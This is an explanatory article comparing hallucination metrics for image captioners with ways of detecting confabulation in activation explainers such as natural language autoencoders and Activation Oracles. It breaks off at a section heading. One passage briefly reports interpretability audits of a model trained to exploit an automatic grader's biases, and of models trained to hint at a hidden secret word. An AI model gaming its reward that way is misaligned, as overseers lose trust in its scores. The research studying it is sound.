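# What image captioning hallucination research teaches about activation explainers that confabulate

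## How image captioners and activation explainers turn vectors into text

Image captioning is the task of describing a picture in words. Most captioners today are vision-language models: language models that take image features as input alongside text. Their captions are fluent and sometimes wrong. One common error is object hallucination, the mention in a caption or answer of an object that is not in the image. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, print five human captions of a photograph in which people pack luggage into a black SUV in an underground garage. If a captioner added that a dog was waiting beside the suitcases, the dog would be a hallucinated object. (The dog is only an illustration.)

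Activation explainers make a similar mistake. An activation explainer is a language model that describes, in ordinary language, the internal state of another language model, called the target model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) ran one on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with input about Korean historical records. The explainer wrote that the text referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a royal chronicle. The text was about records of that general kind but did not mention this chronicle. Researchers call this confabulation, meaning that an explainer makes a fluent claim its input does not support.

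Image captioning research defines hallucination much as activation explainer research defines confabulation. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes objects that are definitely absent (say, a dog in a photo without one) from objects whose presence nobody could confirm from the image (a passport inside a closed suitcase). *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) counts a claim as confabulation if the source text, meaning the text the target model was processing at the time, contradicts it or fails to support it.

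An explainer can also fail by leaving content out. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that names an awards ceremony, its date and its host. An explainer that gets the host wrong has confabulated, while one that outputs only "an award ceremony was held" makes no error but omits most of the content.

Researchers have studied hallucination in image captioning for years, but activation explainers are much newer. Whether the lessons from captioning apply to explainers depends partly on how similar the two kinds of system are internally.

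### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token position from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, and adds it to the vector there. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

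An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Qwen3-8B, a small open model that appears in much of this research, has 36 layers and about 4,000 numbers per vector. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore produces 36,000 activations, or roughly 150 million numbers, none of them labeled.

The position matters because each vector draws only on the text up to that point, so the activation at the last token of a sentence can carry traces of the whole sentence. The layer matters too. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) tried to recover short texts from single activations, and found grammatical structure most prominent in the early-to-middle layers and meaning in the middle-to-late ones. Researchers who build explainers mostly take activations from a middle layer or one slightly later.

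An auditor who chooses the wrong layer can miss what they are looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of an automatic grader. An explainer for a layer just before the midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned this motive. Explainers for a layer two-thirds of the way up often named individual biases, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but did not mention the motive.

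### From image to caption

A vision-language model has three parts, and an image passes through them in order.

1. The **image encoder** divides the picture into small patches and outputs a vector for each patch. Developers usually start from an encoder that has already learned from large numbers of images paired with text.
2. The **connector** (also called a projector, adapter or merger) converts the patch vectors into vectors of the kind the language model takes as input. The encoder's vectors have a different length from token embeddings, and their numbers stand for different things.
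3. The **text decoder** is an ordinary language model. It receives the converted patch vectors and the embedded words of the prompt as one sequence, and generates the caption one token at a time.

LLaVA, the model that Liu and colleagues built, has about the simplest connector possible. It is a single matrix W that multiplies the patch vectors Z:

H = W · Z

The resulting vectors H have the same length as token embeddings, so the language model can process them in the same way. Newer connectors are only slightly more elaborate. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the connector in Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, as a two-layer network that also merges each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of the image encoder and adds them directly to the internal vectors of the language model's first three layers.

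Training usually begins with the connector alone. Liu and colleagues first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only W, so that the model gave high probability to the original captions of 595,000 images. They then unfroze the language model and trained it together with W on 158,000 conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning exercises about images. A text-only version of GPT-4 had written these from human captions and lists of object locations, without access to the images. The Qwen Team followed the same order at a much larger scale. They trained the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then all three parts together on about 2.1 trillion, followed by several rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

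The language model can stay frozen. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a connector with 50 million parameters between a frozen encoder with about 400 million parameters and GLM-5.2, a frozen text-only model with 743 billion parameters. The language model took in the converted patches "exactly as if they were token embeddings". On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with images, the system answered 56.8% of questions correctly, compared with 42.3% without the images.

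Lee and colleagues also looked at where in the system patches turn into concepts. They trained a simple classifier on the connector's output to separate patches of an object from patches of background. It scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and all 78 layers of the language model together added at most 0.03. So the relevant concepts were largely in place before the language model processed the patches. But the converted patches did not resemble word vectors when they entered the model. The cosine similarity between the average image vector and the average text vector was 0.02 at the input and reached 0.91 only by layer 77. A language model can evidently use vectors that don't resemble its usual input, and activation explainers depend on this too.

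### Explainers that answer questions

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) defines the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. Earlier methods inserted activations into an unmodified language model and asked it what they meant, but the results were often brittle. Pan and colleagues instead fine-tuned a copy of the target model to answer the questions.

To train the explainer, the researchers needed activations whose contents they already knew, so they gave the target model an instruction, such as to imagine being a pirate, followed by an ordinary question about the color of the sky. A stronger model wrote question-and-answer pairs about how the target model would behave. For example, the right answer to a question about how the assistant will speak is "Like a pirate". The explainer received the activations and the question, and training raised the probability it assigned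 to the right answer. The dataset had 16,732 examples.

Pan and colleagues sometimes gave the explainer only the activations over the user's question. If it had always received the activations over the instruction, it could have picked out the instruction's words and ignored everything else. The activations over the question still carried some trace of the instruction, because each position draws on earlier ones.

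They took activations from layer 15 of the target model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and inserted them at layer 0 of the explainer in place of the usual vectors. The explainer's first layers don't normally process vectors from the middle of a model, but the explainer learned to handle them during training.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the approach. An Activation Oracle is an explainer that aims to answer any question a user might ask about activations. Its prompt gives the number of the layer the activations came from, then a row of placeholder tokens (plain question marks), then the question. After the oracle's second layer, each activation v goes in on top of the vector h that is already at its placeholder:

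h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Dividing v by ‖v‖ keeps the activation's direction but drops its length, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives it the same length as the vector it is added to. Karvonen and colleagues chose addition because replacing that vector made the activations grow too large during training. Their method resembles Qwen3-VL's additional route, which also adds outside information to the vectors of the first few layers.

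The training data had three parts. The first was the question-and-answer set from Pan and colleagues. The second was a set of yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification tasks, such as whether a review is positive. For the third, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after the activations in the source text. That task needs no human labels, so it can use any text. The three parts had about a million examples in total, and training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on one H100 GPU.

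One test used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word was nowhere in the source text, so an explainer can be right about something the text does not mention.

An oracle can also be right for the wrong reason. In a post about the oracles, Anthropic described a target model that has picked up several facts about a user but has not concluded that the user is Irish. An oracle might draw that conclusion itself and report it as the target model's belief. Anthropic warned that, in the worst case, oracles "might confabulate plausible guesses".

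### Explainers that must rebuild the activation

All of this training needs correct answers, which researchers have only for contents they planted or can look up in the text. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, do not need them. An NLA consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns that text back into an activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the information.

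The verbalizer has the same architecture as the target model. Its prompt is always the same request to describe a vector, with one special token as a placeholder. The activation, multiplied by a fixed constant, replaces that token's embedding, and the verbalizer writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model cut off at the layer the activation came from. It processes the explanation, and a learned linear map converts its vector at the final token into the rebuilt activation.

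With h for the original activation, z for the explanation and AR(z) for the reconstructor's output, training minimizes the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector:

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Training can't start directly from copies of the target model, because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of an embedding and outputs nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used a warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would use there to predict what comes next. They then fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. The summaries are one model's guesses, based only on the text, about what another model might be computing.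 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, and the verbalizer still writes in the style of the summaries (short paragraphs with topic headings) at the end of training.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. At each step, the verbalizer writes explanations for a batch of activations, and the reward for each explanation is minus its reconstruction error. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used GRPO, in which the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Each step also trains the reconstructor, with ordinary supervised learning, to predict the original activations from the new explanations. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model helps keep the text readable. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers began producing garbled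 text even while reconstruction improved.

The standard measure of progress is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation, so the denominator is the error of a reconstructor that ignores the explanation and always outputs the average. That reconstructor has an FVE of 0, and a perfect one has an FVE of 1. If always outputting the average gave an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error were 0.15, the FVE would be 0.70. FVE is typically about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips.

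FVE measures distance between vectors, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the statements in an explanation are true. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In one published example, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The explanation at the line break correctly pointed to "rabbit" as the coming rhyme, but it also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which appears nowhere in the prompt.

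Later, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B at once, plus one vector that pools information from earlier positions. The reconstructor still had to rebuild only the layer-24 activation. The extra input helped with some information that is easier to find in early layers. On six of the secret-word models, even their original NLA had named the word more reliably from an early-layer activation than from layer 24, the layer it was trained on. Qwen3-VL's developers used features from several depths of the image encoder for much the same reason, to keep both low-level and high-level information.

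### Shared parts and borrowed parts

Some explainers have an explicit connector, a design borrowed from vision-language models. Zhao and colleagues, for example, cite LLaVA as the inspiration for Rep2Text. Its connector is a small two-layer network that turns one activation into several vectors in the embedding space of a second language model, which then generates a reconstruction of the source text. Rep2Text recovered about half the tokens in 16-token passages. Fine-tuning the second model as well improved the scores only slightly, so most of the alignment here comes from the connector.

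*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), or UAV, borrows more from vision-language research. It compares two connectors from that field, a multilayer network of the kind used in LLaVA's line of work and a Q-Former, in which a fixed set of learned query vectors extracts information from the input through attention. The training schedule also matches LLaVA's. The connector first learns to reconstruct source texts while the language model is frozen, and then both learn together to answer questions. In UAV's ablations, the connector supplied the facts specific to each input, while tuning the language model mainly improved how it handled the task. Lee and colleagues found much the same for images.

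Pan and colleagues also modeled their question-and-answer data pipeline on the one Liu and colleagues had built for images. NLAs resemble image captioners less, because they use a fixed constant instead of a trained connector. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report from informal experiments that adding a learned linear map in front of the verbalizer helps a little, and they weakly recommend it. Such a map would be nearly the same as LLaVA's matrix W.

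| Part | Vision-language model | LatentQA and Activation Oracles | NLA | Rep2Text and UAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | Image | Source text | Source text | Source text |
| Produces the vectors | Image encoder | Target model | Target model | Target model |
| Connector | Matrix or small network | None; activation enters at an early layer | None; rescaled activation replaces an embedding | Small network or Q-Former |
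| Writes the text | Language model | Fine-tuned copy of the target model | Verbalizer | Language model, often not the target model |
| Training target | Captions and answers | Answers; Activation Oracles also predict nearby text | Summaries, then the activation itself | Source text; UAV then adds answers |

Image captioners and activation explainers are alike partly because engineers reused the same design, so the resemblance is weak evidence that describing images and describing activations are naturally the same problem. The origin of the resemblance matters less for remedies. In both systems, a pretrained language model writes the output one token at a time from a set of unfamiliar vectors, a prompt and its own previous words. A captioning remedy that acts on this text-generation stage can at least be tried on an explainer without much rebuilding. The explainer's reconstructor has no equivalent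 in an ordinary captioner, which would need a second model to redraw the picture from the caption and grade the caption by the result.

The analogy is also less exact than the table suggests. An activation corresponds to the encoder's patch vectors, and the source text corresponds to the picture. But a captioner is meant to describe the picture, while an explainer is meant to describe the activation itself. By that layer, the target model may have discarded much of the source text and may have added its own inferences.

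The main difference between the two problems is that a person can look at an image and see whether there is a dog in it, but nobody can read an activation directly. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) could therefore score captions against human descriptions and labeled outlines of the objects in each picture. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the lack of such a check as the reason for training a reconstructor. Researchers who want to count an explainer's false claims mostly compare them with the source text.

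## Counting invented objects in captions

The most common score for object hallucination in captions is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced it in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, and researchers were still reporting it in late 2026.

### How CHAIR works

CHAIR uses photographs from COCO, a dataset in which annotators outlined objects of 80 types, such as person, dog, chair and laptop. A program splits a caption into words, makes plurals singular and looks up each word in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. A rule keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog. The program then checks whether each object the caption mentions is in the image.

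CHAIR decides what is in an image by combining the outlines with captions that people wrote for the same photograph. Rohrbach and colleagues found that they needed both, because with only one source CHAIR counted errors that the captioning models had not made. For example, COCO's annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, and people call both "table". Human captions, meanwhile, leave out many visible objects.

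There is one version of the score per object and one per caption:

CHAIRi = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with an invented object / all captions

Suppose a photograph contains only a person and a laptop, and a captioner writes "a person at a laptop with a cup and a mouse". Two of the four objects named are not in the photograph, so CHAIRi is 2/4. The caption has at least one invented object, so CHAIRs is 1. The table compares this caption with shorter ones. Coverage is the share of the objects in the photograph that the caption names.

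| Caption | CHAIRi | CHAIRs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person at a laptop with a cup and a mouse | 2/4 | 1 | 2/2 |
| A person with a laptop | 0/2 | 0 | 2/2 |
| A person | 0/1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| An indoor scene | no objects to count | 0 | 0/2 |

The second caption deserves its perfect score. The third gets the same score although it leaves out the laptop, and CHAIR does not penalize the fourth for leaving out everything. Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *THRONE* that a model could name one object correctly in one photograph, write "A natural scene" for all the rest, and get a perfect CHAIR score on the whole test.

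Caption length hardly mattered in 2018, when captions were about nine words long. Between 7.4% and 17.7% of them contained an invented object, depending on the model, and Rohrbach and colleagues saw no obvious link between a model's average caption length and its hallucination rate. Evaluators now ask for much more text. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses the now-usual protocol of asking for a detailed description of the image, with a limit of 512 tokens.

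### Longer captions score worse

Small changes in the request can change the score a lot. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked five models for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". LLaVA's average caption length grew from 64 to 91, and its CHAIRs rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. mPLUG-Owl's average length grew from 36 to 99, and its CHAIRs rose from 25.4% to 76.8%. The ranking on CHAIRi also changed, with LLaVA slightly better than MultiModal-GPT under the first wording and slightly worse under the second.

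Longer captions are more likely to contain an error partly because they name more objects. If each object a model names has a 5% chance of being invented, a caption with three objects has a 14% chance of containing an error, and one with ten has a 40% chance. This explains a rise in CHAIRs but not in CHAIRi, because a longer caption adds to both the numerator and denominator of CHAIRi. Yet LLaVA's CHAIRi also rose, from 10.5% to 18.8%, which suggests that the extra objects in longer captions are wrong more often.

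*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also found that four fairly reliable models invented objects mostly in the middle and later parts of their output. In the captions from 2018, invented objects appeared on average at the sixth word of nine.

The pattern also holds outside COCO and in newer models. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested several models on chest X-rays, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Answers with hallucinations averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for answers without them. The hallucination rate did not rise steadily with length, however. It was 59% in the shortest fifth of answers, 35% in the next fifth and 97% in the longest. The rate in the shortest fifth was higher than in the next partly because one model gave short answers that were often wrong.

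A method can improve a model's CHAIR score just by making the model write less. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) reports that its method lowered CHAIR, but average caption length also fell from 61.1 to 29.6 words and coverage from 0.78 to 0.70. CHAIR still improved when both versions of the model had the same maximum length. But the modified model wrote shorter captions within that limit, so shorter captions may still explain some of the improvement.

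Scores from different papers are hard to compare for the same reason. In *One Token, Two Fates* (2026), one method applied to Shikra scored 16.7 on CHAIR with a 64-token limit and 33.4 with a 128-token limit.

One possible correction is to count invented objects per 100 tokens, as *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) does:

rate = 100 × (invented objects in all captions) / (tokens in all captions)

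For unmodified LLaVA-1.5, the rate was 1.12. The rate accounts for caption length, but a model can still lower it by ending captions early, before the part where errors are more common, or by adding words that name no objects.

AMBER deals with the problem more directly by reporting coverage, the average share of labeled objects that a description mentions. Its 1,004 images have labels for 337 types of object, including background items such as carpet and floor. Wang and colleagues also report versions of the two CHAIR scores. They had annotators list absent objects that a model might plausibly hallucinate in each image, and they measure how often models name those objects.

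On AMBER, OpenAI's GPT-4V was slightly more reliable per object than Alibaba's Qwen-VL, with a CHAIRi of 4.6% compared with 5.5%, but 30.7% of its descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 23.6% of Qwen-VL's. Coverage helps explain this difference, since GPT-4V's descriptions included 67% of the labeled objects and Qwen-VL's only 49%. When Wang and colleagues cut descriptions off at different points, coverage and hallucination both rose with length. Which model is better depends on how much a missing object matters compared with a false one.

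### Checking what a description actually claims

CHAIR also misses many errors, because its vocabulary has only 80 objects. An invented lamp costs a captioner nothing, and neither does the wrong color for a real car. AMBER's longer list reduces the first problem but not the second, at least for free descriptions. (Wang and colleagues test attributes and relations only with yes-or-no questions.)

Word matching creates false alarms too. Kaul and colleagues give the example of "toilet seat", which CHAIR counts as a chair because "seat" is on its synonym list. In another case, a model described a fruit display as inviting for customers. CHAIR counted "customers" as an invented person, although the description did not imply that any were in the picture. AMBER may similarly treat "water" in phrases such as "water bottle" as a separate object.

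Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FaithScore*, replaced word matching with three steps.

1. ChatGPT picks out the parts of an answer that describe the image, and sets aside opinions and general knowledge.
2. ChatGPT splits those parts into single claims, each about one object, color, count, relation or other property.
3. A vision-language model checks each claim against the image.

The score is the share of claims that pass. It needs no list of objects, and its correlation with human ratings was 0.48, compared with 0.17 for CHAIR. Researchers who evaluate activation explanations also split them into claims.

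The third step is the weak one. Jing and colleagues tried seven checkers and chose LLaVA-1.5, which was right about 85% of the time. LLaVA-1.5 was also one of the six models they then evaluated, and it ranked first. It may have been the best, but a model that checks its own descriptions can repeat the mistakes it made when writing them.

FaithScore also doesn't penalize omissions. InstructBLIP, for instance, scored 0.895 on answers that named one object and 0.662 on answers that named ten. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that this can be unfair to models that write more, and recommend reporting average length beside the score.

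THRONE keeps COCO's 80 objects but uses language models to read the descriptions. It asks three small models whether a description implies that an object, such as a chair, is in the image, and each model answers three versions of the question. THRONE counts the result only if all nine answers agree, and otherwise ignores that object for that image. Kaul and colleagues checked the results against human judgments and estimated THRONE's precision at 96%, compared with 91% for CHAIR.

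They then combine precision P (the share of mentioned objects that are present) with recall R (the share of present objects that the description mentions):

F0.5 = 1.25 · P · R / (0.25 · P + R)

This score weights precision more heavily than recall, so an invented object lowers it more than a missing one does, but a model can no longer score well by naming almost nothing. Even the best of the 11 models tested invented roughly a fifth of the objects it named, averaged over object types.

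### Yes-or-no questions

Li and colleagues took a different route and avoided captions altogether. In POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), the evaluator shows the model an image and asks, for example, "Is there a chair in the image?" The standard version uses 500 COCO images with six questions each. Three are about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects come from one of three procedures:

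- **Random:** any absent objects from the COCO list.
- **Popular:** the absent objects that are most frequent in the dataset as a whole.
- **Adversarial:** the absent objects that most often appear together with the objects in this image. A photograph with a keyboard might lead to a question about a mouse.

Models usually do worst on the adversarial questions. InstructBLIP's accuracy was 88.7% on the random questions, 81.4% on the popular ones and 74.4% on the adversarial ones.

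The main POPE score is F1, which weights precision and recall equally:

F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

Precision is now the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of present objects for which the model answers "yes". Half of the questions are about present objects, so a model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. Its F1 is 66.7%, which looks respectable even though the model need not use the image at all. The table compares this strategy and two others that ignore the image with real results on the adversarial questions.

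| Answers | Accuracy | F1 | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always "no" | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.0% | 66.7% | 100% |
| LLaVA | 50.8% | 67.0% | 99.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 66.6% | 71.4% | 66.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 74.4% | 78.5% | 69.0% |

MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question and LLaVA to nearly every one, so Li and colleagues also report the share of "yes" answers.

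LLaVA's tendency to answer "yes" also weakens one of their arguments for POPE. They concluded that POPE is more stable than CHAIRi because LLaVA's F1 varied only between 66.7% and 68.7% across four wordings of the question, while its CHAIRi varied between 10.5% and 18.8% across four caption requests. But a model that answers "yes" to almost every question will have an F1 near 66.7% however the question is worded. A model with more balanced answers would have been a better test.

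In AMBER, Wang and colleagues calculate precision and recall for "no" answers instead of "yes" answers, so a model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of zero. On their questions, mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" 92% of the time and had an F1 of 18.9%. On POPE, where it answered "yes" at a similar rate, its F1 was between 66% and 69%.

### Why the two kinds of test disagree

A model's answers and its captions can contradict each other. Kaul and colleagues showed LLaVA-1.5 a picture of a man hanging clothes on a line attached to a car, and its description did not mention a traffic light. When they asked whether there was one, the model answered yes and described the man as standing near it.

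Across the 11 models, the rank correlation between POPE and THRONE scores was only 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With so few models, the exact figure is uncertain, but comparisons of individual models also show the two scores moving in opposite directions. From LLaVA-1.3 to LLaVA-1.5, the POPE score rose from 73.0% to 86.1%, while the THRONE score fell from 76.5% to 66.8%. Training on more question-and-answer data may help a model answer short questions without making its descriptions more reliable.

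An earlier finding by Li and colleagues seems to conflict with this. Of 1,303 objects that InstructBLIP had answered "no" about, none appeared in its captions. For MiniGPT-4, 5 of 1,445 did. When asked about objects they had mentioned in captions, InstructBLIP answered "yes" 100% of the time and MiniGPT-4 did so 93% of the time.

I think both results can be true, because agreement between a caption and an answer does not make either of them correct.

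A model can invent the same mouse in both. POPE also includes questions about objects the model would never have mentioned unprompted, and a long description gives the model many chances to add objects nobody asked about.

The choice of questions matters as well. POPE covers at most 15% of the possible questions about an image, so Kaul and colleagues also asked about all 80 objects for each of 5,000 images. LLaVA-1.5's F1 fell from 86.1% to 69.7%, and LLaVA-1.3's from 73.0% to 14.3%. They conclude that POPE badly underestimates hallucination.

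Much of such a drop can come from the mix of questions, though. Suppose an image contains 3 of the 80 objects, and a model recognizes all three but wrongly answers "yes" for 5% of absent ones. With three questions about absent objects, it gives 0.15 false "yes" answers on average, so its precision is about 95%. With all 77, the same model gives almost four, and its precision falls to about 44%. The full version is closer to what happens when a model is free to mention anything, but the balanced version is easier to compare with guessing.

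### Label errors

All of these scores depend on correct labels, and COCO's are not always correct. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel the 500 images in POPE. Of the official "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. The errors included a scooter labeled as a motorcycle and parsley labeled as broccoli. Of the official "no" answers, 1.7% were wrong and another 4.3% were ambiguous.

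Most of the errors were false "yes" labels, which favored models that often answer "yes". InternVL2.5-26B, which answered "yes" to 54% of the questions, ranked first of 17 models on the original labels and tenth on the corrected ones. The larger InternVL2.5-78B answered "yes" to only 44% and moved from twelfth to second, apparently because the original labels had counted some of its correct "no" answers as wrong.

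The errors also limit how high a score can meaningfully go. By these figures, a model that answered every clear question correctly would get an F1 of about 94% on the original labels if its answers matched the labels on all the ambiguous questions, and about 89% if they matched on half. The best model Neuhaus and Hein tested scored 90.1%. High scores on the original POPE therefore partly measure agreement with COCO's mistakes.

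Correcting the labels does not make the test much harder. The 17 models scored between 88.2% and 94.2% on the new labels, and Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding tests with harder questions about absent objects, such as DASH-B. Some papers have adopted the corrections, including *Mask What Matters* (2026), which uses them for the COCO part of a larger POPE with 27,000 questions from three image collections.

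### What the scores can still distinguish in 2026

Researchers still use CHAIR and POPE mainly to compare remedies on old models. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (November 2026) reports average POPE F1 scores of 87.7% for LLaVA-1.5 and 85.6% for InstructBLIP, both models from 2023. In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the same two models and Qwen-VL, and improved POPE accuracy by up to 8.4 percentage points. Differences that large are detectable, but they don't show how much a remedy would help a current model that makes fewer of these mistakes.

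Scores for the strongest models of 2026 are scarce. The *POPE* page on LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists only two models, both small ones from Microsoft, at 86.1% and 85.6%. It is therefore unclear whether POPE or CHAIR could still rank the leading systems, though the narrow spread of scores in RePOPE makes it doubtful for POPE.

Harder tests now use several images at once. *What's in Common?*, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether models can identify which objects appear in more than one scene. Most models easily recognized objects in a single image, but the best one scored only 35% on the main test and 1% on a version with more complex scenes. Models hallucinated more when the scenes contained similar objects. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also uses several images, because most existing tests use one at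 a time and cannot show how visual complexity and harder reasoning lead to hallucination.

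## Counting false claims in activation explanations

A language model can check an activation explanation against the source text claim by claim, much as FaithScore checks a caption against an image. Gert Lek, Zixuan Xia and colleagues developed a detailed version of this check for NLAs in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*.

### Three judges with different information

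Lek and colleagues score each explanation with three judges. All three are the same language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but each receives different material.

| Judge | What it sees | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | The explanation and a multiple-choice question | How much a reader can learn from the explanation |
| Source support | The explanation and the source text | False and unsupported claims |
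| Writing | The explanation only | Unclear, contradictory or repetitive wording |

The utility judge must not see the source text, because it could then answer the questions without using the explanation.

The source-support judge splits the explanation into single claims and gives each one a verdict:

- **Supported:** the source text states or implies the claim.
- **Contradicted:** the claim is incompatible with the source text.
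- **Unsupported:** the source text neither supports the claim nor rules it out.
- **Not assessed:** the claim predicts later text or describes the target model's hidden computation.

For the first two verdicts, the judge has to quote the passage it relies on. Two scores follow from the verdicts:

assertion risk = (contradicted + unsupported claims) / (all assessed claims)

confabulated token coverage = (tokens in contradicted or unsupported claims) / (all tokens in the explanation)

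Assertion risk resembles CHAIRi, the share of mentioned objects that a captioner invented. Coverage has a different denominator, which includes predictions and other text that the judge does not assess, so the two scores can be far apart. An NLA that Lek and colleagues trained for Apertus-v1.5-8B, an open model, had an assertion risk of 81% and a coverage of 42%.

The writing judge counts defects, such as an unfinished sentence or two statements that conflict, and must quote each one.

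An explanation that says only "a text about a person" could have an assertion risk of zero, just as "an indoor scene" gets a perfect CHAIR score. The utility judge is meant to catch explanations this vague. It answers questions about the source text, such as its topic, sentiment or tense. It also predicts whether the target model will answer a user, refuse or ask for clarification, and picks the text's true continuation from ten candidates, a task Lek and colleagues call suffix selection.

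A rough idea of the topic may be enough for many of these questions, so they added a harder test. Take the sentences "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and the question of who lent the book. The judge answers the question about the first sentence twice, once from that sentence's own explanation and once from the explanation of the second sentence, which serves as a "hard negative". The score compares the probabilities it gives to the right answer, "Alice":

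hard-negative separation = log [ p(right answer | own explanation) / p(right answer | hard negative) ]

An explanation that mentions only that a book was lent scores zero, because it fits both sentences equally well. Lek and colleagues built 658 pairs of similar texts, and the NLAs they trained averaged roughly 1.2 to 2.4, so the right answer was typically 3 to 11 times as probable with the right explanation as with the wrong one.

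They also report that most of the separation came from the wrong explanation lowering the probability, rather than the right one raising it. This is partly arithmetic. With two options and no explanation, the judge gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The right explanation can at most double that, which raises the log probability by log 2, or 0.69, while the wrong one can push the probability toward zero, which lowers the log probability without limit. If both explanations in a pair are good, and each makes the judge 90% sure of the correct answer for its own text, the right one raises the log probability by log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, and the wrong one lowers it by log(0.5/0.1), or 1.61. So a large drop does not show that the explanations are misleading.

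### Scoring one explanation by hand

In one of the source texts, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. Lek and colleagues print an excerpt in which an NLA for Qwen generates a supposed quotation of this text's final clause. The quotation gives the person's full name as Kristopher Ellis, then the last name as Scott Gellell, then the full name as Tracy Ellzell. The excerpt ends with a statement that a period or a continuation must follow.

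One reasonable way to split the excerpt is this:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The text ends with a clause about someone's real name | Supported |
| The full name is Kristopher Ellis | Contradicted |
| The last name is Scott Gellell | Contradicted |
| The full name is Tracy Ellzell | Contradicted |
| A period or a continuation comes next | Not assessed |

Three of the four assessed claims are false, so the assertion risk is 75%. The false quotation takes up 21 of the excerpt's 29 words, so coverage is about 72% (counting words instead of tokens). The writing judge isn't given the real name, but it can still find a defect because the three names conflict.

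The result depends on how finely the judge splits the text. If it treated the three names as one claim about the person's real name, assertion risk would fall to 50% while coverage stayed the same. This makes scores from different papers hard to compare. Bazzani and Mossing report claim accuracy, the share of checkable claims about the text that are correct, which is in principle close to one minus assertion risk. But they used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, and a third of their 1,000 test documents were chatbot conversations, so a claim accuracy of 40% in their paper need not correspond to an assertion risk of 60% in the other paper.

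The excerpt still has some value because it conveys that the text has just revealed someone's real name. Two of the invented surnames end in "-ell", like Grizzell, so the excerpt may also preserve part of the name's spelling.

### Useful explanations with mostly false claims

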